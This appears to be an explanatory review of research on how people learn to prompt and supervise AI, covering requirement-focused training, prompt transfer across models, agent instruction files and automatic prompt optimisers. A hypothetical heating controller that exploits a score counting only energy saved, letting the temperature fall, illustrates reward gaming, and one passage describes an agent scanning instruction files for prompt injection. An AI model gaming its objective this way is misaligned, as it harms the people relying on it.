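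The ROPE group practised on Tetris and an email proofreader. They described their requirements to a chatbot that had the reference list and gave hints about anything they had missed or got wrong. If someone forgot the title above the Tetris board, it might ask what was on top of the board. If someone wrote only that keys should move the pieces, the software could show a version in which pieces moved upwards. In a sample of these sessions, the feedback was right 88.6% of the time. The other group watched a 20-minute video about clear instructions, personas, formats and worked examples, then practised the same two tasks with ChatGPT.

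The ROPE group's average score rose from 21.9% to 40.9%. The other group started at 24.8% and gained 0.7 points. The difference in gains is too large to attribute to chance, even with 15 people in each group. But the ROPE group still had a lot to learn. Its best score after training was 63%, while experts in a pilot study had scored 100%.

ROPE mainly taught people to leave out fewer requirements. The average number of missing requirements per participant fell from 5.6 to 3.2, while the number of wrong or ambiguous ones rose slightly, from 0.5 to 0.7. Prompts with more omissions tended to produce worse output (a correlation of −0.49), but the number of wrong requirements had almost no correlation with output quality (0.05). Ma and colleagues suggest that a model can often correct a wrong requirement but has trouble supplying a missing one. If a prompt gives Connect4 the wrong number of columns,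 for instance, the model may be able to correct it from other versions of the game, but its training wouldn't include the rule that this version crosses out the winning cells.

The comparison probably understates the harm of wrong requirements. Participants averaged fewer than one such error each, so the number of errors varied little, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Some errors are also much worse than others. If the manager tells her agent to delete inactive customers when she meant to mark them, the agent will have no basis for correcting her.

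It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the focus on requirements, because only the ROPE group had a tutor that knew the answers. Such a tutor might have helped people learn other prompting skills too. Ma and colleagues think the tutor's consistent feedback was key. People who practised with ChatGPT found its replies unpredictable, and one said she had lost confidence in her ability to communicate with AI. Ma and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which beginner programmers may not have improved at prompting in 75 minutes, even though they could see the generated code and test cases. Watching a model fail doesn't seem to be enough to teach beginners prompting if they can't tell which part of the prompt caused the failure.

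The ROPE group also put more work into its prompts after training, averaging 19 minutes and 796 characters, compared with 14 minutes and 458 characters in the other group. Taking more care may be part of what they learned, but a test on the same day can't show whether it lasts. It also can't show whether people could do the same without a target to copy, since the participants were describing a finished game or assistant in front of them. The manager has to decide how her letters should look before she can describe them, and no chatbot has a list of reference requirements for her shop.

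### Whether software or a better model closed the gap

Such training still seems useful even though optimisers can rewrite prompts automatically. Ma and colleagues ran the participants' prompts through Prompt Maker, a popular optimiser that adds things like roles and headings. On average, it supplied 0.5 missing requirements per participant and corrected 0.3 wrong ones. The second group had gained 0.7 points between the first test and the final one. When the optimiser rewrote only the group's final prompts, the gain rose to 7.3 points, still well below the 19.1 points that the ROPE group had gained without the optimiser.

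The optimiser could add requirements that most people would want, such as a message when a game ends in a tie. It did not add the instruction to cross out the winning cells to any of the 51 prompts that lacked it. It also introduced mistakes. Five participants had asked for a list labelled A, B, C, and it changed four of these to numbered lists. When two people used the word "interactive", it added a request for a full web application, which GPT-4o then built badly.

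Prompt Maker was a simple tool that did not use the output of the original prompt, so a better optimiser might have closed more of the gap. But even a better optimiser would need some evidence of what the user wanted, such as an example of the finished game, to discover that the winning cells should be crossed out. The participants had that evidence, but their prompts were Prompt Maker's only input.

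Ma and colleagues also gave the same prompts to o3-mini, a reasoning model that came out after GPT-4o. The ROPE group's gain rose to 23 points and the other group's to 2. Training mattered more with the better model because that model carried out more of what the prompts asked for. GPT-4o had sometimes ignored good requirements. For example, when it built Connect4 with graphics rather than plain text, it showed whose turn it was for only one of the six participants who had correctly asked for this.

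Models newer than o3-mini may guess more of the ordinary requirements, which would help untrained people most. A model can also ask questions, as GPT-6 Astra often does, whereas the participants' prompts had to work without conversation. Ma and colleagues expect questions to help only up to a point, because a model that asks about everything becomes tedious, and a model may not detect that an unusual requirement is missing.

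### A tutor inside the code editor

Mehra, Singi and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Coach*, tested a similar tutor on professionals. Prompt Coach runs inside a programmer's code editor, rates each prompt on eight qualities and asks questions about the weak ones. If a prompt doesn't mention errors, the tutor might ask what the program should do when a list is empty. Fifteen developers at Accenture, with an average of 9.6 years' experience, wrote prompts for three programming tasks, spent an hour with the tutor, and then wrote prompts for three new tasks without it.

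Their average score rose from 63.0 to 71.7 out of 100, and 13 of the 15 improved. The table shows the average score for each quality.

| Quality | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 79.9 | 79.7 | −0.2 |
| Output requirements | 70.1 | 77.9 | +7.8 |
| Specificity | 68.6 | 72.1 | +3.5 |
| Adaptability to different inputs | 66.9 | 69.6 | +2.7 |
| Testability | 59.3 | 69.2 | +9.9 |
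| Context | 56.6 | 69.9 | +13.4 |
| Error handling | 52.6 | 68.7 | +16.1 |
| Constraints | 50.5 | 66.5 | +16.0 |

The developers already wrote clearly, and an hour of coaching did not change that. Like the beginners in the ROPE study, they improved most by adding what they had left out.

This is much weaker evidence than the ROPE experiment because there was no control group. The developers might have improved with an hour of ordinary practice. They also all did one set of three tasks before the session and another set of three afterwards, so the second set may have been easier to describe. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping the order of the tests for some participants.

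Another weakness is that GPT-4.1 scored the prompts using the same instructions the tutor had used to coach the developers, so they had spent an hour learning the scoring criteria. It rated how well a prompt covered qualities such as constraints, while Ma and colleagues checked each requirement against a list of what the program had to do. In the task of calculating the number of years between two dates, for example, a developer could probably raise her score by adding a limit on memory use that nobody needed. Mehra and colleagues did not measure whether the prompts led to better code or whether the developers remembered the lesson later.

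They also compared the developers' first scores with their years of experience and found a correlation of only 0.11. They conclude that prompting is a distinct skill that programmers don't pick up just by programming. That may be true, but with 15 people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.6, which includes fairly strong relationships in either direction.

### Learning by long use

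Most people learn to prompt by using a chatbot rather than taking a course. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared Claude users during one week in February 2026. Those who had signed up at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than everyone else. The report's summary describes the difference as a 10% higher success rate, presumably the same gap in relative terms.

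The gap might exist simply because long-standing users bring easier tasks. When Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, such as valuing a particular company, the gap fell to about 3 points. It was about 4 points after Anthropic also adjusted for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use.

This could mean that people learn from experience, or that early users were different to begin with, perhaps more technical. Even people doing the same kind of task can differ in skill. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, and also that people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data.

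Dropout alone could produce a gap of this size. Imagine 100 new users, 50 of whom succeed in 60% of their conversations and 50 in 50%, for an average of 55%. Nobody improves, but 40 of the less successful users quit within six months. The remaining 60 average 58.3%, so they look 3.3 points better than a new group of users. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from the day they signed up. It says it will be able to separate these effects better over time.

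Claude itself judged whether each conversation succeeded. A conversation can show whether the user seemed satisfied, but usually not whether the letter stated the right amount or the code worked the next day. If experienced users say more clearly what they want and when they have got it, their successes may also be easier for Claude to identify.

Even if all of the gap came from learning, 3 to 4 points would be a small gain from six months or more of use. But it can't be compared directly with the 19 points from 40 minutes of ROPE training, because the ROPE tasks had many unusual requirements that a beginner was likely to miss, while many everyday requests to Claude need very little specification.

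Anthropic also found that long-standing users handed over whole tasks less often and went back and forth with Claude more. The company had expected the opposite. If experience explains the difference, long use may teach people to stay involved in the work, which is closer to supervision than writing a better first prompt is. But early users may always have worked this way.

### When a prompting lesson doesn't improve judgement

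An older experiment shows that a prompting lesson can improve people's work on some tasks without protecting them from mistakes on others. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group who worked without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a prompt engineering overview made up of videos and documents on using the model effectively. The results first appeared in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), and were published in a journal in March 2026.

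About half of the consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most growth potential. The researchers had designed the case so that GPT-4 would probably get it wrong. A spreadsheet seemed to contain all the necessary figures, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. Other graders, who did not know the right answer, rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was.

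| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence and persuasiveness (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who had received the overview were the fastest and the least often correct. The two GPT-4 groups differed by about ten points, which was not quite significant by the usual standard, since a gap at least that large would arise by chance 8 to 10% of the time. The overview may have done no harm, but it is very unlikely to have helped by more than a point or two.

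Dell'Acqua told MIT Sloan that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The overview may have made the tool seem familiar, and so made them more willing to do this. That would fit the shorter times, but the experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

It also covers just one task of this kind, with a model from early 2023. A current model might well solve the case. The result still shows why training in prompting shouldn't count as training in when to trust the answer. A later section covers how well people check a model's work.

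### How much each skill improves

None of these studies separately measured skill at finding effective wording. The nearest evidence comes from the other half of the consultants, who developed an idea for a new shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the quality of their work by 1.31 points without the overview and by 1.48 with it. This general lesson in prompting therefore added about 0.17 points, some of which may have come from learning what the tool could do rather than from better phrasing. People who watched the video in the ROPE study gained close to nothing, though that test depended mostly on requirements.

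The strongest evidence is that people learn to state requirements. The ROPE group's overall gain of 19.1 points is the average of 25.4 points for the requirements in the prompts and 12.7 points for GPT-4o's output. People roughly doubled their scores in 40 minutes, but the output improved only about half as much as the prompts. Prompt Coach also found gains of about 16 points for constraints and error handling, but it had no control group, so it's unclear how much of this came from the coaching.

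Testing and revising improved too, though the evidence is weaker. At the end of the ROPE study, participants ran their prompt for the assistant in ChatGPT and could revise it after seeing the results. Of the 15 people who had watched the video, five changed nothing, eight made superficial edits such as correcting the grammar, and two changed a requirement. In the ROPE group, eight of the 15 made substantial changes to their requirements, and five of those eight were fully successful. With groups this small, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

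ROPE did not teach people to invent good test cases, and Ma and colleagues say this skill still needs work. Many participants, especially those who didn't know Connect4, never checked what happened when the board filled up without a winner, so they left out the message for a tied game.

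## Does the skill carry over to new models, agents and other AI systems?

Suppose the company behind the shop manager's agent replaces its model. She still has her saved prompt, with its rules about duplicate records and unpaid invoices, and whatever she learned by writing it. Either can carry over without the other. The prompt may stop working on the new model even though she is now good at writing prompts, or it may keep working for years after she has forgotten why she included half the rules.

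Psychologists call it transfer when a skill learned in one setting helps a person do better in another. Near transfer is to a similar setting, such as from driving a car to driving a van. Far transfer is to a dissimilar one, as when chess lessons are supposed to improve children's arithmetic. Researchers often find near transfer in experiments but seldom find far transfer. For someone who writes prompts, next year's version of the same chatbot is a near setting. An agent that can delete records is further away, and a system that takes no written instructions is further still.

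### Old prompts on a better model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, measured how well prompts keep working when the model is upgraded. In December 2023 they gave each participant one of 15 target images to reproduce by writing prompts for an image generator. Participants had up to 25 minutes to submit at least ten prompts. The generator retained nothing from earlier attempts, so each prompt had to describe the image from scratch. Participants earned $4, plus $8 if their best image put them in the top fifth.

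The researchers randomly assigned each person, without telling them which, to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting every prompt before DALL-E 3 received it. All three models came from OpenAI. The final analysis covered 1,893 people and 18,560 prompts. The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and using CLIP, a neural network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, to measure how similar each image was to the target.

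People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher on this scale than people using DALL-E 2. This is a modest difference of 0.19 standard deviations, which means the average DALL-E 3 prompt scored higher than about 58% of the DALL-E 2 prompts. The DALL-E 3 group also wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the text in both groups, so the extra words were not padding.

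The researchers then ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. The table shows the average scores relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written for DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| Prompts written for DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

If Q is the average score of a set of prompts on a model, the whole gain from the upgrade splits into two parts:

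gain = [Q(new model, old prompts) − Q(old model, old prompts)] + [Q(new model, new prompts) − Q(new model, old prompts)]

The first bracket is the model effect, which came to 0.0084, or 51% of the gain. The second is the prompting effect, which made up the other 49%. A company that upgraded to DALL-E 3 but kept its old prompts would have got only about half of the improvement.

The split depends on which change comes first, though. If the company had rewritten its prompts before upgrading the model, the new prompts would have added 0.0020, which could easily be chance, and the new model would then have added 0.0144. Prompting would account for 12% of the gain. Both calculations are correct. They differ because a longer description helps only when the model can use the detail, so much of the improvement came from combining the two changes.

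The 49% estimate is also imprecise. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.001 to 0.015. Adapted prompts could therefore account for anything from 6% to 90% of the gain.

Weaker performers gained more than strong ones from the upgrade as a whole, but the gain from adapting their prompts did not differ detectably between the two groups. This kind of adaptation therefore does not seem to benefit only experts.

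In the third group, GPT-4's rewriting erased 58% of the improvement that DALL-E 3 had brought (95% interval: 40% to 76%). Jahani and colleagues found that GPT-4 often added irrelevant details to the prompts or slightly changed their meaning. OpenAI had built the rewriting step to produce better pictures, but the participants wanted to copy one particular picture. The rewriting might have helped someone who only wanted an attractive image. The optimiser in the ROPE study failed in a similar way.

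### More work for the prompter, or less?

Jahani and colleagues also argue that a better model encourages people to put more effort into their prompts. They base this on a formula for quality, in which θ is the model's capacity, s is the user's skill and x is the effort she spends:

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

If we subtract k from her return for each unit of effort, her return is highest when her effort is ln(θs/k) / (θs). This best level of effort rises with the model's capacity only while θs is less than e times k (about 2.7k). Beyond that point it falls, so the formula predicts that people can do less when the model is good enough. With k at 0.1, the best effort is 3.5 units when θs is 0.2, peaks at 3.7 when θs is about 0.27, and falls to 2.6 when θs reaches 0.8.

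The participants did write longer prompts for DALL-E 3, but that was one upgrade from a model that could do little with detail. Anthropic, by contrast, cut Claude Code's system prompt by over 80%. Whether a user should expect to write longer or shorter prompts probably depends on whether her old prompt was short because the model couldn't use more, or long because it needed reminders.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people than about prompts. Each participant used only one model, so the results can't show whether practice with DALL-E 2 would have helped with DALL-E 3. They do show that ordinary people can adapt to an unfamiliar model by trial and error in about 20 minutes. If the model-specific part of the skill can be learned that quickly, losing it in an upgrade matters little. But adapting was unusually easy for the participants because they could see the target beside every attempt,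 whereas the manager has no perfect customer letter to compare hers with.

### Moving prompts between language models

In *PromptBridge*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance is lost when a prompt moves from one language model to another. They used software to search for the best prompt for each model. The transfer gap is the new model's score with the old model's best prompt, minus its score with its own best prompt. The table gives three cases from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems.

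| Prompt tuned for | Used on | Score | Score with that model's own best prompt | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | o3 | 92.27% | 98.37% | −6.10 |
| GPT-5 | Llama 3.1 70B | 68.70% | 79.47% | −10.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% | −2.44 |

Some loss is built into the definition, since no borrowed prompt can beat the best one. A company also can't tell from the gap whether it will be worse off after switching. If it moves from GPT-4o to o3 and keeps its prompt, it will score six points lower than it could have, but it may still score higher than before.

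GPT-5 lost only about four problems out of 164 with the prompt tuned for Llama, while Llama lost more than four times as much with GPT-5's prompt. If stronger models generally do better with prompts written for other models, most upgrades will cause few problems, and more will arise when a company moves to a cheaper model. One pair of models can't establish that, but *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found similar signs. It cut the worked examples in prompts to the minimum that each of six models needed, then tried each shortened prompt on the other models. The prompt for Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all five, while the larger Qwen-2.5-72b did well with a wide variety of the others' prompts.

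Prompts that software has tuned closely to one model seem to transfer worst. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimised system prompts for 11 models and tried each on the other ten, using 400 questions about whether one statement follows from another. On average, a prompt optimised for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4% compared with the model's ordinary prompt. Prompts that corrected one model's typical mistakes did not usually correct those of other models.

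Some prompts do carry over to other models. *PromptEvolver* (2026) used software to refine descriptions of pictures for one image model, and the descriptions kept their advantage on two others. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (2026) trained a model to write prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those prompts also helped a smaller and a larger Gemini, at least on one type of task.

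*A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* offers a likely explanation for these mixed results. It tested prompts for a labelling job with 128,000 examples and found that instructions about meaning carried over reliably between model families, but the parts that enforced an output structure or followed one provider's formatting needed adapting. Some of these differences are quite arbitrary. Wang and colleagues point out, for example, that Llama 3 has a special role for tool calls, "ipython", that GPT models don't have. Such model-specific details are almost absent from a plain description of a picture, but may make up nearly all of a prompt optimised against one model's errors.

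By this reasoning, the manager should keep the line "Leave alone any account with an unpaid invoice" in her prompt, because that is how her shop works whichever model she uses. She added a second copy of the rule in capital letters because the old model kept forgetting it, so she should try deleting that copy for the new model.

Her test cases should carry over even better. If she has kept twenty past orders with letters she was happy with, she can rerun them the day the model changes. One run of each may not be enough. In its upgrade guide, *GPT-5 Prompt Migration and Improvement using the new prompt optimizer*, OpenAI runs a single programming prompt 30 times before changing anything, because the model may choose a different approach each time.

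There is weaker evidence that a person's skill, as well as the prompt, carries over to a new model. Prompts by people who had taken the ROPE course did even better on a newer model than on the one used in class, and Anthropic's long-standing users kept their small lead after the company adjusted for which model they used. Both results fit the idea that skill in stating requirements transfers well to similar settings, but neither study tracked the same people from one model to the next.

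### What is different about an agent

When the manager uses a chatbot, she sees every reply before anything else happens. If the letter is wrong, she throws it away and rewrites the prompt. People in the image experiment learned this way, and it works because a bad attempt does no harm.

An agent acts on its instructions, so a vague phrase that a user would have cleared up in her second message to a chatbot may govern two hundred steps before she sees any result. She also has to make decisions that never come up in a chat window, such as which tools to provide, what the login permits, and where the agent must stop, for example after the first fifty merges or before it removes anything. To choose good stopping points, she has to know which steps she can undo. Using a chatbot gives her no practice at this because she can undo every step by closing the window.

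Part of her prompt will probably move into a reusable instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. Whether the model sees a given rule then depends on the program around it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that they load these files differently. Hermes uses the first file it finds in a fixed order, so a rule in CLAUDE.md goes unread if the project also has an AGENTS.md. Hermes also scans each file for signs of prompt injection and blocks the whole file if it finds any. A file that quotes a malicious instruction as a warning might therefore be blocked, including all its other rules. Gemini CLI first checks whether the user trusts the folder. Mistral Vibe adds a subfolder's instructions only when the agent opens a file there.

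Excellent rules written for one of these agents can therefore have no effect in another. The user can easily check by asking the agent to list the rules it has loaded, but she has to know that it might not have loaded hers.

### Tests of instruction files

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written their own instruction file. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task with no file, with the developers' file, and with a file the agent had generated using its maker's recommended command. The team also tested generated files on 300 older tasks from well-known projects. An attempt succeeded if the changed code passed a set of tests.

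| File | Tasks | Change in success rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by the agent | 300 older tasks | −0.5% | 0.87 |
| Generated by the agent | 138 new tasks | −2.0% | 0.37 |
| Written by the developers | 138 new tasks | +2.4% | 0.21 |

None of these changes is distinguishable from chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files raised the cost of a task by 20% on the older set and 23% on the new one. Files written by a stronger model were not reliably better.

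The agents did follow the files. When a file mentioned uv, a tool for managing Python packages, agents used it 1.6 times per task, compared with fewer than 0.01 times when the file didn't mention it. They used project-specific tools 2.5 times per task when the file named them and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, read more files and reasoned more, which accounts for the higher cost.

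So the instructions changed how the agents worked without changing how often they succeeded. This agrees with experiments on small models, which suggest that prompts select among skills a model already has. The success rate therefore misses much of what the files are for. If a team wants everyone to use uv, instructions that get agents to use it are useful even though the tests would pass either way. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to requirements the agent could not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

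The files were least useful as a guide to the project. Eight of the 12 developer-written files contained an overview of the code, as did nearly all the files generated by three of the four models. But agents with these files took no fewer steps to reach the first relevant piece of code than agents without them. One model, GPT-5.1 mini, even spent steps searching for the instruction file and rereading it, though its text was already in the prompt.

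*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the opposite effect on cost. With an AGENTS.md file, agents wrote 20% fewer tokens on average, and the median task time fell 29%, from 99 seconds to 70. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* suggests the two studies disagree because one used OpenAI's Codex and the other used Claude. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also tested Codex and its costs went up.

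The contents of the files may be a better clue. In one project that *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* examined, the file included a warning that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Without the warning, Claude ran the full set 3.7 times per attempt. With the file in its prompt, it did so 2.4 times and finished about a quarter sooner. This result comes from only five tasks and could be chance. But an agent can't learn how long the tests take from reading the code, and would otherwise find out slowly and at some expense. Including such facts in a file could save money, though instructions to run extra checks would add to the cost.

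The same study found no clear effect on correctness, but with only 17 tasks, it would have missed even a 30-point improvement 43% of the time, by its own calculation. In one near miss, the developers wanted a program to renew its login before expiry, but the agent made the program retry after a failure. A general instruction file about the project would not have prevented this mistake, but one more sentence in the prompt might have.

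In the same study, Claude and Codex both attempted 15 of the tasks, and their success rates correlated at 0.75. Someone who has learned which tasks one agent can handle therefore has a fair idea of what the other can handle. But six of the 15 tasks were borderline for exactly one of the agents, meaning that it succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Supervisors most need to watch borderline tasks, and their knowledge of which tasks are borderline is the part of their experience that carries over least well.

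### Leading people and leading agents

If directing AI draws on the same abilities as directing people, some of the skill is much older than prompting. In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested 249 people as team leaders. Each led six teams of three human followers and six teams of three GPT-4o agents. About half led the human teams first.

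The teams solved puzzles such as finding the fault in a machine. Each member received eight clues, some of which no one else had, and followers could talk only to the leader. The leader had to question them, work out which of five answers the clues ruled out, and divide 100 points among the five according to how likely each one was. If the clues ruled out three answers and left the other two equally likely, the leader should give those two 50 points each.

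Leaders made a large difference. A good leader (one standard deviation above average) solved 53% of the problems, and a poor one (one standard deviation below) solved 10%. The correlation between a person's results with human teams and with AI teams was 0.67. Six puzzles give only a rough measure of anyone's ability, however, and random error in two measurements makes their correlation look weaker than it is. The standard correction is

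corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

where a reliability of 1 means a test without random error. Here it amounts to dividing by about 0.83, which gives 0.81.

The researchers controlled for typing speed, fluid intelligence and skill at solving the same sort of puzzle alone, because these could explain some of the correlation. After these controls, the corrected correlation was still 0.69, with a 95% interval of 0.57 to 0.81. The uncorrected figure was 0.52.

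Good leaders of both people and AI agents asked more questions, had more back-and-forth with their teams, and said "we" and "us" more often. The number of words they wrote made no difference. Five measures of communication together accounted for only 8% of the variation among leaders of AI teams. Cheerful language was clearly associated with better results from people, but only weakly with better results from agents.

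The finding about word counts comes from a different kind of task than the image experiment, where longer prompts went with better results. In the image experiment, the person had information that the model needed. Here the followers had the information, and the leader had to get it out of them. Lessons in prompting mostly give people practice at supplying information, but a manager whose agent has just been through 40,000 customer records has to get information from the agent, so she needs to know what to ask.

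Weidmann and colleagues measured ability and trained nobody, so their result does not show that practising on AI makes people better at leading humans, or the reverse. Social and general intelligence might help people do both well, even if practising one does not improve the other. The researchers also made the two tests as alike as they could, with the same kind of puzzle, the same chat window and followers who had no reason to mislead. The agents could not delete anything, and the leader did not have to write a specification or check finished work.

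### Guessing what the model knows

Riedl and Weidmann (2025), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, looked for an ability that matters specifically when people work with AI. They analysed 667 people's answers to reasoning questions, with and without a model's help. GPT-4o raised scores by 29 percentage points and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B by 23. People who did poorly alone gained the most, but those who did well alone still had the best results overall.

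Riedl and Weidmann found that solving problems alone and solving them with AI are separate abilities. People with better theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows or believes and adjust to it, got better results with AI but not when they worked alone. The researchers conclude that working well with AI depends mostly on inferring what the model does and doesn't know, rather than on secret keywords.

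*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) reports more results from the same study. People improved even on questions the model could not answer alone, so they were not merely copying its answers. Those who gained most on these questions also tended to gain most on the ones the model could answer (correlation 0.80). The model's help mattered more as the questions got harder. People went from a wrong answer alone to a right one with AI on 17 to 19% of the easiest questions and 31 to 38% of the hardest. Some of these gains may come from having a second try.

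They also report that someone with no theory of mind would get no benefit from AI. Their estimate is −0.07, but its interval runs from −0.84 to 0.70, so a sizeable benefit remains possible.

Riedl and Rosas describe the ability as a mixture of knowing when to delegate, breaking problems down, questioning the answers and relying on them to the right degree, which is close to a description of supervision. The ability also seems general, since people did not need a separate skill for each question. But the analysis covers only one AI partner, GPT-4o, so it doesn't show whether someone who works well with that model would work as well with another. Like the leadership study, it measured what people could already do. It did not test whether a lesson or a year of practice improves people's guesses about what a model knows.

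### Systems that take no instructions

Many AI systems don't read prompts. The shop's website may have a recommender, which chooses products to show each visitor based on what people have clicked on and bought. The warehouse may have a heating controller trained by reward, which learned by trial and error which actions earn the highest score. The manager directs such systems mainly by choosing what the score measures.

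Her feeling for effective wording is no use here. Her habit of looking for unstated requirements could be more useful than before. Yang and colleagues found that a language model fills many gaps sensibly, but a heating controller has no background knowledge to fill them with. If its score counts only the energy it saves, letting the paint in the warehouse freeze won't lower that score.

Once she has spotted the gap, she still has to turn the requirement into a number. Suppose the controller loses one point for each degree below 15 and gains one for each pound saved on energy. If each further degree saves two pounds, the controller will keep letting the temperature fall. She has to decide how many points a degree should be worth, or set a minimum temperature in the thermostat that the controller cannot override. Prompting gives little practice in this, because someone who asks for a letter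 that is "short but friendly" leaves the model to balance the two.

Testing should partly carry over. She still has to choose revealing cases, such as a cold night or a customer who buys a single gift for a grandchild, and compare what happens with what she wanted. But she can read a letter in a minute, while a recommender's faults may show up only in the average behaviour of thousands of visitors over several weeks. To find them, she might have to show half the visitors the old recommendations and compare sales and returns. Theory of mind could even mislead her into assuming that the controller has some idea of what she meant.

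These conclusions are inferred from the skills involved, because none of these studies trained people to prompt and then measured how well they supervised a different kind of system. An experiment could test this by giving half of a group a course like ROPE while the other half spent the same time using a chatbot without the lessons. Everyone would then write a score for the heating controller, or choose an agent's permissions and stopping points. If the second half had no chatbot practice, the first might do better only because they had become more comfortable with AI.

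## Can software write the prompts instead?

The optimiser in the ROPE study rewrote each prompt once and never ran it. Stronger prompt optimisers test each rewrite on real cases and keep the ones that score higher. A careful person does the same, but software can do it thousands of times.

### The problem and the loop

Suppose the shop manager wants a prompt that sorts customer emails into refunds, deliveries and everything else, and she has 200 old emails that she has already sorted by hand. The optimiser has to find

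p\* = arg max E[score(p, x)]

Here p is a prompt and x is an email picked at random from all those she might receive. The score is 1 if the model sorts x correctly with prompt p, and 0 if it doesn't. E is the average score over all such emails, and arg max means the prompt that makes this average highest. The optimiser estimates the average from the 200 emails she has, because nobody can compute it over emails that customers haven't written yet.

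Developers train a model by adjusting its weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. This doesn't work for ordinary text, because no word is slightly more than "refund". An optimiser therefore has to guess and test. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure. With the manager's emails divided into 80 for training, 80 for validation and 40 for a final test, it would go like this:

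1. Run the current prompt on the 80 training emails.
2. Collect the failures. There might be 12, mostly from customers asking where their refund is, which the model filed under deliveries.
3. Show a language model the prompt and the failures, and ask for several revised prompts. One of them might add the line "An email about a late refund counts as a refund."
4. Score each revision on the 80 validation emails.
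5. Keep the best one and return to step 1.

After a few rounds, the optimiser runs the best-scoring prompt on the 40 test emails, because the best of many prompts wins partly by luck. Suppose twenty prompts would each sort 70% of emails correctly in the long run. If their errors are independent, there is about an even chance that at least one will sort 18 or more of the 20 validation emails correctly, a score of at least 90%.

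*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports that a prompt for rating code quality matched the reference rating exactly for 80% of the 15 projects used to tune it, but for only 51.9% of the full set of 54.

### From guessing phrases to reading failures

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues, 2022) introduced APE (Automatic Prompt Engineer), one of the first optimisers of this kind. APE showed a language model five solved cases, asked it to guess the instruction behind them, scored the guesses and kept the best. With InstructGPT, its instructions did at least as well as people's on all 24 simple language tasks in one test. APE needed only solved cases and a way to score answers, but it did not analyse why an instruction had failed.

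*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced OPRO, a method that shows a model its earlier prompts and their scores so that it can build on the better ones. The best-known prompt found this way is "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." With it, Google's PaLM 2-L solved 80.2% of a set of school arithmetic problems, compared with 71.8% with "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. The model solved only 58.8% with a longer sentence from the APE paper, so that sentence had not transferred well to this model.

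OPRO also needed many runs to find one good sentence. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) followed the original procedure of 100 rounds, with up to eight new prompts per round, and tested each prompt on 3.5% of the training problems, or about 260. That comes to up to roughly 200,000 answers.

According to *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026), a developer using DSPy, a later tool, describes a system as a program of modules, each with a stated input and output, and DSPy turns the program into optimised prompts. The manager's developer might define one module that takes an email and returns a category, and another that takes the category and the order and returns a letter. The developer still has to supply a measure of success and, for the DSPy optimiser MIPROv2, examples with correct answers. MIPROv2 searches for the best combination of instructions and worked examples.

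TextGrad (2024) replaces the gradients of ordinary training with written criticism. A language model criticises the output, and the software uses the comments to revise the prompts at each step of the system. Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari note in *PrefPO* (2026) that this method reduces the need for labelled examples, because the critic can work from written criteria.

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced an optimiser that reads the full record of an attempt, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any messages from the scoring program. For example, a message that the date is in the wrong format is much more useful than a score of 0.

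GEPA also keeps any prompt that does best on at least one example, unless another prompt makes it redundant. Suppose prompt A sorts eight of ten emails correctly and prompt B sorts only five, but those five include the two that A misses. GEPA keeps both and may revise B next. On four tasks with a small open model, this approach raised the average score by 12.4 points, while always revising the top scorer raised it by 6.1.

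The table shows average scores on six tasks, including mathematics, searching for facts and following instructions.

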